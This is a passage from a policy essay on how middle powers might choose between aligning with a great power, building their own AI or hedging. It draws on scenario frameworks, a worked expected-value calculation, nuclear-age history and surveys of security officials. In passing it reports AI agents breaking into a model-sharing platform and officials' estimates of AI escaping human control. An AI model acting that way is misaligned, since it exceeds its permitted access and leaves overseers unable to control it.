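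Allying with a superpower may still be a reasonable choice despite the poor odds, because a neutral country faces most of the same dangers. A war between the United States and China would hurt neutral Brazil as well as Japan, a US ally, and so would an AI that nobody could control. The winner might also treat neutral countries no better than allies. An alliance may help the patron win or make it more willing to share, but it can also make the ally a target and take away its freedom to bargain with the other side.

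The paper offers no better strategy that middle powers could follow alone. Two of the four people who wrote the doctrines paper work for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues want governments to set up international controls without waiting to agree on whether superintelligence is near. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race? (2026)* examines whether self-interest could lead states to a moratorium. Middle powers are not safe even if progress is slow. If AI stops improving before it can automate research, foreign companies might still automate much of a middle power's economy, which would leave its diplomats with less to bargain with.

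### Speed and the frontier premium

Winter-Levy and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in October 2026, described four possible futures for middle powers. These differ in the speed of frontier progress and the size of the frontier premium, and each has its own best strategy.

| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |
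| Slow progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |

Believers in imminent AGI expect Chokepoint World, where progress is fast and the premium large. It requires that large amounts of computing power keep bringing dramatic gains, and that the leading companies protect their methods and block distillation, which is training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. The United States must also stay ahead in chips, partly through export controls. Washington would then have the motive and the means to ration the best models. Winter-Levy and colleagues see an early sign of this in the restrictions it imposed, and later lifted, on Anthropic and OpenAI models in 2026. They suggest that the best bet for some middle powers is to hold a position in the supply chain, or some other source of mutual dependence, that would make the United States reluctant to cut them off.

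The names of the other three worlds suggest where they belong in the matrix and what a government should do in them. In Transform or Die, powerful AI would arrive quickly and almost everyone could get it. A country would fall behind if it were slow to reorganise its firms, armed forces and public services, and building an expensive national model would help little. In Tiered Access, a few suppliers would control the best systems and decide what each customer gets, but slower progress would give governments time to negotiate a better tier or develop substitutes. In Adopt for Advantage, the mildest of the four, models would be cheap and similar, so a government could change suppliers easily and concentrate on using AI well, which is close to what Leicht and Ball recommend.

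Winter-Levy and colleagues looked for policies that work in several scenarios, since nobody knows which one will occur. They judge that holding a supply-chain chokepoint is valuable in almost all of them, and advise governments to keep options open where the right choice is unclear. But they also warn against waiting for certainty, citing Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s and China's in electric-vehicle infrastructure in the 2010s. Both investments succeeded, but governments have also backed industries that failed, and a fair estimate of the returns would have to include them.

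The advice on chokepoints also depends on when decisive AI arrives. If the superpowers can replace a foreign supplier in about five years, as the companion paper implies, the supplier would still have its leverage if decisive AI arrived in three years, but might have lost it if AI took fifteen. A government that expects a long timeline would have to keep finding new chokepoints.

The frontier premium is just as hard to estimate. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip, describes a "rubber-band dynamic" in which open models repeatedly catch up with the frontier within months. It adds that this could end if companies get better at protecting their work. Stanford FSI points out that some uses need only "good enough" AI while others need the best, so one country can face different premiums at once. Its tax office might do well with last year's open model, while its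 cyber-defence agency is already in Chokepoint World because it has to stop attackers who use the newest models.

### Eight worlds seen from Washington

Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the US government, wrote a similar analysis for American policymakers. Their *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in *Foreign Affairs*, describes eight possible worlds, based on two possible answers to each of three questions. Will AI reach superintelligence, or will it remain "bounded and jagged", brilliant at some tasks and poor at others? Will rivals find breakthroughs easy to copy? Is China racing to the frontier, or planning to imitate what others invent and sell it cheaply?

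| World | AI's ceiling | Catching up | China | Suggested American strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Consider a new Manhattan Project; tighten export controls as far as enforceable; manage risk with Beijing |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Protect the lead, pace development for safety, give allies selective access |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Race defensively; harden infrastructure; work even with China to keep AI from rogue states and terrorists |
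| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to strengthen defences, or hold back; spread American systems |
| 5 | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Fund research and manufacturing for the long term; sell systems abroad early |
| 6 | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Use a comfortable lead for safety and prosperity; offer partners access but keep critical parts at home |
| 7 | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Finance AI exports and license or release safe models widely |
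| 8 | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the default worldwide |

The table is advice to the United States, but other governments can use it to anticipate US offers. If superintelligence is possible and hard to copy, Washington guards its models and supplies only countries it trusts. If AI is bounded and easy to copy, Washington gains little from secrecy, so it funds data centres abroad and may give models away. AI Frontiers reaches a related conclusion by different reasoning: great powers can restrict access to AI when its value is mainly military, but have to spread it through their economies, and ideally their allies', when its value is mainly commercial.

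A middle power's best strategy therefore depends on what Washington expects as well as on its own forecast. Suppose a government privately thinks superintelligence is close while American officials still see AI as an export industry. It should sign long contracts and install as much computing capacity as it can before those officials change their minds. If American officials thought superintelligence was close and the government did not, they might refuse it models that it had not thought important.

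Sullivan and Feldman suggest choosing the most likely world, testing each policy against it, and then checking that the policy would not be disastrous in the most dangerous worlds, such as World One. They prefer policies that work in several worlds or that officials can reverse. They admit that the three answers influence one another, since China decides whether to race partly by judging how fast AI is advancing and how easy it is to copy. World Two looks unstable because they expect China to start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence.

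The arrival date of superintelligence barely matters in this framework. An official who expects it in 2028 and one who expects it in 2045 would both plan for Worlds 1 to 4, although only the second has time to train engineers and build power stations. Sullivan and Feldman also discuss only briefly a future in which China reaches superintelligence first and others cannot catch up, and they treat it as a harm for Washington to manage. A country choosing between the United States and China would need a much fuller account.

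### Selling support for access

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, gives middle powers a plan for only one future. Its newsletter essay, by a British writer, says American companies will probably develop superintelligence and the United States could end up producing something like 99% of world output. The advice is for liberal democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

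In its first stage, middle powers should help the United States compete with China and demand frontier AI in return, on the same commercial terms as American firms and with comparable access for their armed forces. They should host American companies' data centres, buy a lot of AI and invest in the companies that make it, so that cutting them off would hurt the United States. They should not build frontier models of their own, because catching up would be too hard.

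Access to AI might be enough to keep countries outside the United States prosperous. AI creates value when combined with factories, skilled workers, suppliers and trusted brands, most of which are in those countries. If competition keeps AI prices down, the owners of those assets could receive much of the gain. This hopeful assumption fails if AI and robots replace the factories and workers instead of making them more productive.

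The plan requires middle powers to make a credible threat that, if Washington refuses them access, they will move towards China and ultimately sell it the chips and chipmaking equipment they had been selling to the United States. The essay acknowledges that few politicians would consider this today. American officials may also doubt that Japan or Taiwan would strengthen a neighbour they fear, in which case the threat would not secure access. The bargain also depends on a close race. If the United States were certain to win, it would need less help and have less reason to grant access in return.

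The second stage is a fallback in case the first fails. While they still have leverage, middle powers should insist that any American superintelligence be designed to refuse orders to attack or subjugate them. This is an attempt to solve the commitment problem by building the promise into a machine that cannot break it, instead of relying on a president who could. To be binding, the design would have to withstand retraining, a new law, a successor system and even an attack by the American military. The essay concedes that this would mean permanently handing political and military power to an AI, and that outsiders would struggle to verify the design.

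Others who expect AI to be just as important give the opposite advice. Anton Leicht, interviewed by Reed, fears that countries without frontier AI will remain customers at best, with little defence if the dominant power wants their land or a military base. He therefore proposes a joint frontier AI project among allies. His main disagreement with Forethought's analysis is over whether such a project could catch up.

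In *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, Cristina Caffarra (2026), a critic of Europe's reliance on American technology, rejects the idea that frontier models are central to all economic value and that Europe must offer permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks to obtain them. In Forethought's account, an American data centre near Frankfurt gives Germany leverage that discourages Washington from cutting it off. Caffarra argues that tying European industry to American AI companies would deepen their hold on it. Which view is right depends largely on how much advantage frontier models offer over open ones. If German firms could switch to an open model within weeks, Germany would have little need to make concessions for American goodwill.

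### A worked example

A small calculation with invented numbers can show how these beliefs interact. Suppose a middle power can align with a great power, build its own AI, or hedge between the two sides. AI turns out to be either fast and decisive or slow and ordinary, and the government scores each result from 0 to 100.

| Strategy | Fast, decisive AI | Slow, ordinary AI |
|---|---|---|
| Align | 60 | 40 |
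| Build | 10 | 80 |
| Hedge | 45 | 60 |

Building scores 10 in the fast world because the national programme finishes too late, and 80 in the slow world because it creates a domestic industry. Aligning secures access in the fast world but costs money and reduces independence in the slow one.

Let *p* be the probability that the government gives to fast, decisive AI. The expected score of each strategy is its fast payoff times *p* plus its slow payoff times (1 − *p*):

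- Align: 60*p* + 40(1 − *p*) = 40 + 20*p*
- Build: 10*p* + 80(1 − *p*) = 80 − 70*p*
- Hedge: 45*p* + 60(1 − *p*) = 60 − 15*p*

Building and hedging are equally good when 80 − 70*p* = 60 − 15*p*, which gives *p* = 20/55, or about 0.36. Hedging and aligning are equally good when 60 − 15*p* = 40 + 20*p*, which gives *p* = 20/35, or about 0.57. The government should therefore build if *p* is below 0.36, hedge if it is between 0.36 and 0.57, and align if it is above 0.57. Its forecast could rise from 0.37 to 0.56 without changing its strategy, but even a small revision that crosses either threshold would change it.

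So far the patron always keeps its promises. Now let *r* be the patron's reliability, the probability that aligning pays off in the fast world, and suppose that the ally gets nothing there if it does not. The fast payoff of aligning becomes 60*r*. If the only choices are aligning and building, the two are equal when

60*rp* + 40(1 − *p*) = 80 − 70*p*, or *p* = 40/(60*r* + 30).

With a perfectly reliable patron (*r* = 1), aligning is better when *p* exceeds 0.44. If *r* is 0.5, *p* has to exceed 0.67. If *r* is below one in six, aligning is never better, even for a government that is certain of fast AI.

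Distrust can therefore cancel the effect of short timelines. Suppose a government starts with *p* at 0.5 and complete trust in its patron. Aligning scores 50 and building scores 45, so it aligns. New AI results then raise *p* to 0.6, but the patron cuts off a model without warning and the government lowers *r* to 0.5. Aligning now scores 34 and building scores 38, so the government moves away from its patron even though it has become more alarmed about AI. An observer who knew only its forecast would have expected it to move closer.

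If governments can also hedge, and hedging's payoffs stay the same, aligning is even more fragile. Once *r* falls below 0.75, aligning's fast payoff is below hedging's 45, so no forecast justifies an exclusive commitment. In practice, a hedging government may also depend on the unreliable supplier, which would lower that payoff too.

The 80% chances used earlier for the Vassal's Wager give an *r* of 0.41 and a break-even *p* of 0.73. But a great-power war or a runaway AI would hurt the builder too. If those two failures reduce the builder's fast payoff to zero, the break-even *p* falls to 0.69. A government comparing these strategies should therefore worry less about dangers it would face under either one, and more about whether it has picked the winner and would be treated well by it.

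The calculation is useful for checking consistency. A minister who accepts these payoffs, puts *p* at 0.7, trusts the patron completely and still wants to build has either made a mistake or is acting on something not in the table, such as national pride or a large domestic software industry. The calculation also shows which estimates are worth debating. The break-even depends on how much better aligning is in the fast world and how much better building is in the slow one, so adding 20 points to every score in a column would not change it.

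The example doesn't show whether governments behave this way. Winter-Levy and colleagues compared middle powers' investments in supply-chain leverage, national models, adoption and talent, and concluded that few governments or analysts were considering the full range of futures. The direction of the effect is also uncertain. In the example, a rising *p* pushes a government towards a patron, but Clancy and Naugle expect more countries to seek control over their own AI as the technology becomes more capable. The example would produce their result if its payoffs were different, and the algebra cannot establish which payoffs real governments have in mind.

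Different beliefs can lead to the same choice. Suppose open models are good enough that building scores 40 in the fast world instead of 10. Even with a fully reliable patron, aligning is then better only when *p* exceeds 0.67, the same threshold as when the patron's reliability was halved. Two governments with *p* at 0.6 could both build national models, one because it distrusts Washington and the other because it thinks open models are good enough. A firm American guarantee of access could persuade the first government to align, but not the second, which already trusts Washington and would change course only if open models fell behind.

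## What the nuclear age shows about expectations and alliances

The early nuclear age left better evidence of how real governments weigh these choices. In the 1940s, British ministers had to decide whether to rely on the Americans or build their own bomb when nobody yet knew how it would change war. Historians can now read many of the ministers' minutes, cost estimates and private messages.

### How Britain lost its partner

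Britain initially led the United States in work on the atomic bomb. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need as little as 1 to 10 kilograms of uranium-235, and the British government launched the world's first project to design one. When President Roosevelt proposed a joint effort in October 1941, the British government responded coolly. By July 1942 the Americans were overtaking Britain, and the responsible minister, Sir John Anderson, warned Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was a "dwindling asset". Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Britain joined the American programme as junior partner, and each country promised not to use the bomb against third parties without the other's consent.

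In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill also agreed in writing to continue full collaboration after the war, but they did not tell Congress. In August 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, also called the McMahon Act, which banned sharing nuclear information even with close allies. Minutes in the State Department archives show Dean Acheson, a senior American diplomat, later telling British and Canadian officials that Congress might have to learn of the wartime arrangements. The legislators who ended the collaboration did not know that anyone had promised it, so this was not quite the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell describe.

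Three weeks after Hiroshima, Prime Minister Clement Attlee told colleagues that the atomic bomb had made the modern conception of war obsolete and that bomb-proof basements were a waste of money. He wanted the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to act together to avert disaster. Time magazine reported that Churchill and Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin asked the House of Commons that November to accept a temporary American monopoly on making atomic weapons. The belief that the bomb changed everything first led Attlee to seek international control, but it did not stop leading politicians from trusting Washington for the time being.

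Fourteen months later Britain decided to build alone. Ministers had lost access to American knowledge, and talks on international control were going badly. Nothing suggests that they had come to think the bomb more powerful. But Britain's interest in a bomb predated the Act. *What's the Context?* (2022), an essay on the British government's history blog, notes that nobody objected when Churchill told Parliament in November 1945 that he took it as agreed that Britain should make atomic bombs. *Minutes of Meeting of Prime Ministers* (1946), from the archives of Australia's foreign ministry, shows that Attlee was already discussing British research arrangements with Commonwealth prime ministers in May 1946. The Act probably had more influence on Britain's decision to work alone than on its wish for a bomb.

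In November 1946 Attlee wrote to Bevin that Britain should not give the Americans the impression "that we cannot get on without them", adding that it could and, if necessary, would. At a meeting on 25 October, Hugh Dalton, the chancellor, and Stafford Cripps, the trade minister, had argued that the economy could not afford £30–40 million over five years for a plant to produce uranium-235. According to a chronology from the British Academy, Bevin overruled them by insisting on a bomb with a "bloody Union Jack on top of it". That wording comes from an official's recollection on television in 1982, so it is weaker evidence than the minutes of the decisive meeting on 8 January 1947. In those minutes, Bevin argued that Britain could not accept an American monopoly and that other countries might build bombs too.

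Attlee and five other ministers took that decision in secret, without Dalton or Cripps. Parliament learned of it sixteen months later. *What's the Context?* stresses that the weapon would take about five years to build, so ministers could not wait to see whether they would need it.

British ministers decided to build an atomic bomb in January 1947, before the Soviet Union had one and more than two years before NATO promised American protection. These dates fit poorly with the common explanation that London doubted the United States would defend it once Soviet weapons could reach American cities. Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, describes this explanation as part of a broader theory that he criticises.

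### What the British bomb bought

In January 1948 Britain gave up its right to be consulted before the Americans used the bomb, and let them have more of the uranium the two countries controlled jointly. In return it received limited technical information. Britain traded lasting sources of influence for modest access, the kind of bargain that is risky according to Powell's theory.

Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952. Within a month the United States tested a thermonuclear device hundreds of times as powerful, and Britain was years behind again. In 1954 Churchill's government decided to build a hydrogen bomb, partly to keep Britain's influence as a world power. The first fully successful test came in November 1957, a month after the Soviet launch of Sputnik gave Washington a new reason to want capable allies. In 1958 Congress amended the Act to let the United States share weapons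 information with allies that had already made "substantial progress" themselves. Only Britain qualified, and in July the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, twelve years after the Act had ended their partnership.

The independent programme thus helped Britain return to depending on the United States, on better terms. Britain adopted an American warhead design, and in 1960 it cancelled its own long-range missile in favour of an American one. A government that builds mainly to be free of its patron would not do this. A British Academy review of the cabinet papers finds almost no trace of the Gaullist idea that a great nation should not put its ultimate trust in anyone else.

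### Similar beliefs, different choices

*Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro, 2016) explains such choices by willingness and opportunity. A state is willing to build a bomb when the gain in security exceeds the cost, which requires a serious threat that no ally reliably covers. It has the opportunity when attacking its programme would leave an enemy worse off than living with its bomb. A strong state can deter such an attack by itself, while a weak one needs an ally. An ally's protection therefore reduces a state's need for a bomb but also makes it safer to build one. The theory explains these choices mainly by a state's threats and allies, and gives forecasts only a small role.

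France, like Britain, had interests that its protector, the United States, did not share. The United States declined to bomb the forces besieging the French at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam in 1954, and in 1956 it forced Britain and France to abandon their invasion of Egypt. Britain then repaired its relationship with Washington, while France sped up its weapons work and tested a bomb in 1960. France's atomic energy commission had kept that work going through a series of short-lived governments, so domestic institutions mattered too. In December 1962 President Kennedy offered both countries American Polaris missiles. Britain accepted, but France, under Charles de Gaulle, refused. The two governments disagreed about how far to trust the United States as a supplier, and because they were judging the same missile, their views of the technology cannot explain the difference.

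West Germany was more exposed to attack than either, but in 1954 it promised not to make nuclear weapons on its soil as part of the deal that let it rearm and join NATO. Its chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, worried that the Americans would withdraw troops, and he still explored joint production with France and Italy until de Gaulle ended the talks in 1958. Adenauer had publicly described tactical nuclear weapons as little more than a development of artillery, a much milder view than Attlee's, but he wanted access to them anyway. Outside pressure was the main restraint. Debs and Monteiro cite considerable evidence that both superpowers promoted the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 largely to keep West Germany non-nuclear.

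Japan's government had as much evidence as any of what the bomb could do. After China's first nuclear test in 1964, Prime Minister Eisaku Satō told the American ambassador that it was common sense to have nuclear weapons if one's neighbour did. President Johnson then reaffirmed that the United States would protect Japan. A secret Japanese study later concluded that a bomb was technically feasible but unwise, because of its cost, public opposition and the alarm it would cause abroad. But Japan kept the ability to enrich uranium and reprocess plutonium, which would let it build a weapon sooner if it ever decided to.

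Sweden had no formal ally. Its armed forces wanted a bomb, but the governing Social Democrats were split, so from 1958 the government postponed the decision and paid for research that kept the option open. Officers gradually realised that the bomb would take money from aircraft and tanks. They also came to doubt that a war in Europe would involve the limited nuclear strikes they had planned for, and many expected American help despite Swedish neutrality. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. A changed expectation about the technology did more to change policy here than in the other cases, though cost and politics favoured the same change.

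South Korea is closer to a controlled test, because American behaviour changed abruptly while South Korea's view of nuclear weapons did not. In *Atomic Assurance*, Lanoszka (2018) describes how the United States decided in 1970 to withdraw one of its two infantry divisions, cutting its troops there from 61,000 to 40,000. By August, President Park Chung-hee had set up two bodies to oversee an eventual nuclear weapons programme. The number of American tactical nuclear weapons in the country had not changed, and a North Korean raid on Park's residence in 1968 had not led him to do the same. The Ford administration later used South Korea's economic and technological dependence to push it into abandoning the programme, although violations of nuclear safeguards continued into the early 1980s.

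Jacques Hymans's *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006) gives more weight to leaders. Hymans argues that the desire for a bomb comes mainly from "oppositional nationalists", who combine fear of a particular enemy with great pride in their own nation. Such leaders are rare, which would explain why most countries that could build a bomb never did. Lanoszka agrees that Park fits this profile but objects that his personality cannot explain why he acted in 1970, since it had not recently changed.

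Sagan's main warning is that scholars often start from a decision to build and work backwards to the threat that "must" have caused it. In India, which tested a device ten years after China did, he finds a long quarrel inside the government. The head of the atomic energy commission claimed that fifty bombs would cost less than $21 million, a figure that left out the reactors and plants needed to make them. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved the 1974 test with a small circle of advisers and told her defence minister ten days beforehand. Her public support rose by a third within a month. Sagan concludes that domestic politics explains the timing better than security does, though he concedes that the evidence is not proof. *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* replies that security concerns shape domestic politics. This is often true, but it makes the security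 explanation harder to refute.

### The record of nuclear forecasts

According to Yusuf's *Predicting Proliferation* (2009), official predictions about the spread of nuclear weapons were mostly far too high. The most famous is Kennedy's. In an October 1960 debate, he cited indications that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have "a nuclear capacity" by the end of 1964 (Carnegie Endowment, *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation*, 2003). As president in March 1963, he said he was "haunted" by what might follow if efforts to agree a nuclear test ban failed.

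| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence, August 1949 | First Soviet bomb most likely in mid-1953 | Soviet test five days later |
| US intelligence, 1957 | Canada, France and Sweden could build a bomb within ten years | Only France did |
| US intelligence, 1957 | Up to 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1961 | Four |
| Kennedy, 1960 | 10, 15 or 20 nations with nuclear capacity by the end of 1964 | Five with weapons |
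| Defence Secretary McNamara, February 1963 | At least eight new nuclear powers within a decade | Two: China and Israel |
| Kennedy, March 1963 | Perhaps 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 | Six in 1970; seven in 1975, counting India |

In 1963, Kennedy forecast a total of 15 to 25 nuclear states "unless we are successful" (*The President's News Conference*, Kennedy, 1963). Yusuf describes this as the number of new nuclear states, but it included those that already had weapons. The test ban followed in August 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Some of the predicted nuclear states may never have emerged because governments acted on the forecast, though nobody can say how many.

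Forecasters were wrong largely because they assumed that countries able to build a bomb would want one. In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence secretary, wrote that no country able to build one had yet resisted the temptation. This was then roughly true of a handful of countries, but it was a poor guide to what the next twenty would do.

Governments often underestimated how fast determined rivals would build nuclear weapons. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, expected the Soviet Union to need twenty years, and President Truman thought it might never succeed, according to Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*. A study described on the political science site Good Authority found that, since the 1960s, intelligence agencies had underestimated a country's nuclear progress ten times as often as they had overestimated it. Governments could make this mistake while also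 overestimating how many countries would start a programme, because the two predictions are separate.

This suggests that a government considering AI should forecast what the technology can do separately from what other states will do with it. It also shows why a government may need to act even when its forecast could be wrong. Suppose a government expects to need its own system in ten years, and building one takes six. If the need could arise four years earlier than forecast, as the Soviet bomb did, the government has to start now. Sweden could wait because its research shortened the time it would need later.

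### Where the comparison with AI fails

Hiroshima showed every government at once what an atomic bomb could do. Stalin reportedly told his scientists that it had "shaken the whole world" and demanded a bomb as soon as possible. AI has had no equivalent demonstration, which limits what the nuclear cases can show about it. Governments broadly agreed that the bomb was enormously destructive, so their choices differed mostly because of trust, cost and politics. They disagree about AI itself, and that disagreement could affect their choices much more than disagreement about the bomb did.

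The US government owned the American bomb programme, and Congress could end sharing with one law. Frontier AI comes from private companies that want foreign customers, which gives Washington a commercial reason to keep access open. But that access is easier to withdraw than the knowledge British scientists brought home from the wartime project, which was enough to build much of a bomb. A country that rents an American model over the internet learns little about how to build one and can lose access overnight, as foreign users of two Anthropic models did in June 2026.

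Japan and Sweden lost little economically by giving up the bomb. They could still build nuclear power stations, and their manufacturers could compete without nuclear weapons. Giving up advanced AI could make a country's firms less productive as well as weaken its army. Few governments will therefore give it up, so their choice will be whether to build AI or buy it, rather than whether to build it or go without, as it was with the bomb.

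In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argues that states adopt a military innovation if they can afford it and can reorganise themselves to use it, and that those that can't may seek an ally or become neutral. Nuclear weapons required a lot of money but relatively little reorganisation. If good open models remain cheap, a state's ability to reorganise its armed forces and ministries around AI will matter more than its budget. If frontier models have a large advantage over open ones, states will need both money and reorganisation, and more of them will need a patron.

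AI also spreads and becomes obsolete faster than nuclear weapons. Britain took almost six years to go from deciding to build a bomb to testing one, even with experienced scientists, whereas anyone can copy an open model's weights in hours. A bomb built in 1952 could still destroy a city in 1962, but a ten-year-old AI model would be of little use against current ones. A government that wants to keep its options open, as Sweden did with nuclear weapons, would therefore have to keep renewing its chips and expertise.

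## Surveys, experiments and crisis exercises with officials and experts

Governments' papers on AI are mostly secret, unlike the British cabinet papers on the atomic bomb. Researchers therefore ask officials and experts what they expect, or put them in an invented crisis and record what they recommend.

Three recent surveys asked directly about expectations. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of people who work or have worked on national security, conducted for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (Brandt and Segal) analyses a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) poll of foreign policy experts. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, surveys strategists and forecasters every year about the coming decade, most recently in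 *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026).

| Survey | Dates | Responses | American share | Main question about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | 30 April–15 July 2026 | 111 | All based in the US | When will AGI-like systems emerge? |
| Brandt and Segal | 30 April–16 June 2026 | 362 | 84% of those who gave a location were in North America | How many actors will be able to build frontier AI in 2035? |
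| Aylward and colleagues | November–December 2025 | 447, from 72 countries | About half were US citizens | Will AGI exist by 2036? |

### When American officials expect AGI

The median respondent to the IST survey expected "AGI-like" systems in 2032. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues used the term for AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. About 63% of respondents expected such systems by 2032, and 80% by 2035. The median forecast for superintelligence was 2038, although twenty respondents thought AI would never reach it.

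Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe these dates as close to those of professional forecasters, comparing them with the AI Futures Project's model and a question about "weakly general" AI on Metaculus, a forecasting site. The LEAP panel's median of 2050 is much later, perhaps partly because LEAP's definition of AGI also includes a price limit.

The respondents do not represent the American government as a whole. IST found the 350 people it invited through professional networks and other participants' suggestions, and offered $150 to those who finished. About 87% of respondents had served in government, but some of them have since left. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, publishes a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Officials who think AI is unimportant had little reason to spend up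 to 50 minutes on the questions, so the true median among officials is probably later than 2032. When IST asked for the years by which respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of each milestone, 17 gave years that were out of order.

Many respondents were alarmed as well as impatient. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. Only 26% saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, so many respondents must have had failures far short of catastrophe in mind when they answered the question about control. The report also emphasises that 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. But only 56 people gave concrete answers about both the risk and the level they would accept, so the 61% is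 about 34 people.

Respondents who expected AGI soon did not all agree on how to balance speed and safety. About four in five of the people surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expected AGI by 2035, and the other 20% or so expected it later or not at all. Across the whole group, 38% chose a balanced approach, 29% leaned towards speed and 32% towards safety. The groups leaning towards speed and towards safety were each larger than 20%, so both must have included people who expected AGI by 2035. Timelines might still make one answer more likely, but Tkeshelashvili and colleagues did not test for such links.

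Most respondents (54%) expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 7% expected it to reduce that risk. A majority (61%) wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, but only 44% had confidence in international coordination as a way to prevent catastrophe, the lowest figure for any method. Respondents agreed most about nuclear weapons, with 96% saying that humans must make any decision to use them. That rule does not depend on a forecast about AI. One respondent suggested that the decisive contest might be over whose models the governments and armed forces of third countries adopt, a contest in which middle powers are the customers.

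A new survey might find even shorter timelines, since several respondents said theirs had shortened in recent months. Tkeshelashvili points out in Mauro's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the survey also closed just before the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

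### Who will be able to build it

The CFR survey is more useful for beliefs about catching up. Respondents used a 100-point slider to indicate whether they expected two or three actors or dozens to be able to build frontier AI in 2035. Some 46% expected concentration and 54% expected diffusion. Only 10% chose a score between 40 and 60, so most respondents clearly favored one outcome.

Brandt and Segal suggest that the camps may disagree about whether adding computing power will keep improving models, or may understand "diffusion" differently. The question also doesn't cover the frontier premium, so a respondent could expect concentration but think it hardly matters because open models will be good enough.

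Expectations of concentration fell with age, from 61% among respondents aged 35 to 49 to 53% among those aged 50 to 64 and 32% among those aged 65 or over. The 29-point gap between the youngest and oldest of these groups is unlikely to be due to chance, even though they contained only 65 and 95 people. Age also affects the overall result, because 41% of those who gave their age were at least 65. About 57% of respondents aged 35 to 64 expected concentration, whereas a majority of the full sample did not. Most serving officials are of working age, so they may be more worried about dependence on a few suppliers than the full sample suggests.

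The two camps mostly agreed about the prospects for common rules. More than 80% of respondents expected AI governance in 2035 to be closer to fragmented than coherent, so a majority of each camp must have thought so. Their pessimism therefore can't come mainly from either camp's view of who will be able to build AI. Respondents considered a bilateral agreement between the United States and China the most likely trigger for a binding multilateral one, and more than 70% thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent.

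Most respondents also thought that if developing countries became major players in AI, it would be because of a shift towards smaller models that use less energy, rather than new alliances or clever diplomacy. If they are right, which partners these countries choose matters less than how the technology develops. But this is almost entirely the view of outsiders, since sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and North Africa, and South and Southeast Asia each accounted for under 1% of the respondents who gave a location.

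The Atlantic Council's survey covered more of the world than IST's. Aylward and colleagues defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities "across any task", and 58% of the Atlantic Council's respondents expected it by 2036. In IST's survey, 80% expected AGI-like systems by 2035. Nationality is only one possible reason for the difference, because the Atlantic Council asked its questions about six months before IST did and did not choose its respondents for their work on AI.

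Its respondents were almost evenly divided on which country would lead in technological innovation in 2036, with 47% choosing the United States and 44% China. Respondents from the Global South rated China's future power higher than others did. If governments join the side they expect to win, as Schweller's "wave of the future" idea suggests, this regional difference could influence their choices more than any disagreement about when AGI will arrive. However, the ratings concern China's power in general rather than AI specifically, and just under a fifth of respondents, fewer than 90 people, came from the Global South. That is too few to describe any one government's view.

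### Would a different forecast change the strategy?

The Atlantic Council compared beliefs about power with beliefs about alliances. Among respondents who expected the United States to be the leading military power in 2036, 70% thought it would keep its security alliances and partnerships, compared with 49% of those who expected another power to lead. The 21-point difference is substantial, but the influence could run in either direction, because losing allies would make the United States weaker. Respondents were also making predictions, and a person can expect an alliance to survive without wanting to join it. Comparing when officials expect AGI with which partners they prefer would be more relevant here, but cause and effect would be just as hard to separate.

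A survey experiment can avoid that difficulty. Researchers would randomly divide officials into two groups, tell one that AGI is likely within three years and the other that it is thirty years away, and then ask both whether their country should align with a great power, build its own AI or hedge. Because the groups were random, a large enough difference in their answers would show the effect of the forecast. Other versions could keep the date fixed and vary how threatening AI sounds or how quickly open models catch up. The surveys by IST, CFR and the Atlantic Council were not designed to do this. CFR came closest by asking how events such as an accident or a war would change respondents' forecasts, but it did not ask how a changed forecast would alter their strategy.

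Such experiments need more officials than most researchers can reach. If half of the officials in one group would favour alignment and each group had 55 people, about half of IST's sample, the effect would have to be about 25 percentage points for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it. To have the same chance of detecting a 10-point effect, they would need nearly 400 officials in each group. Few middle powers have that many people working on AI strategy. Researchers could recruit members of the public instead, but ordinary citizens don't negotiate chip deals and may know little about what their country could realistically build.

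### Advising the president in an AGI crisis
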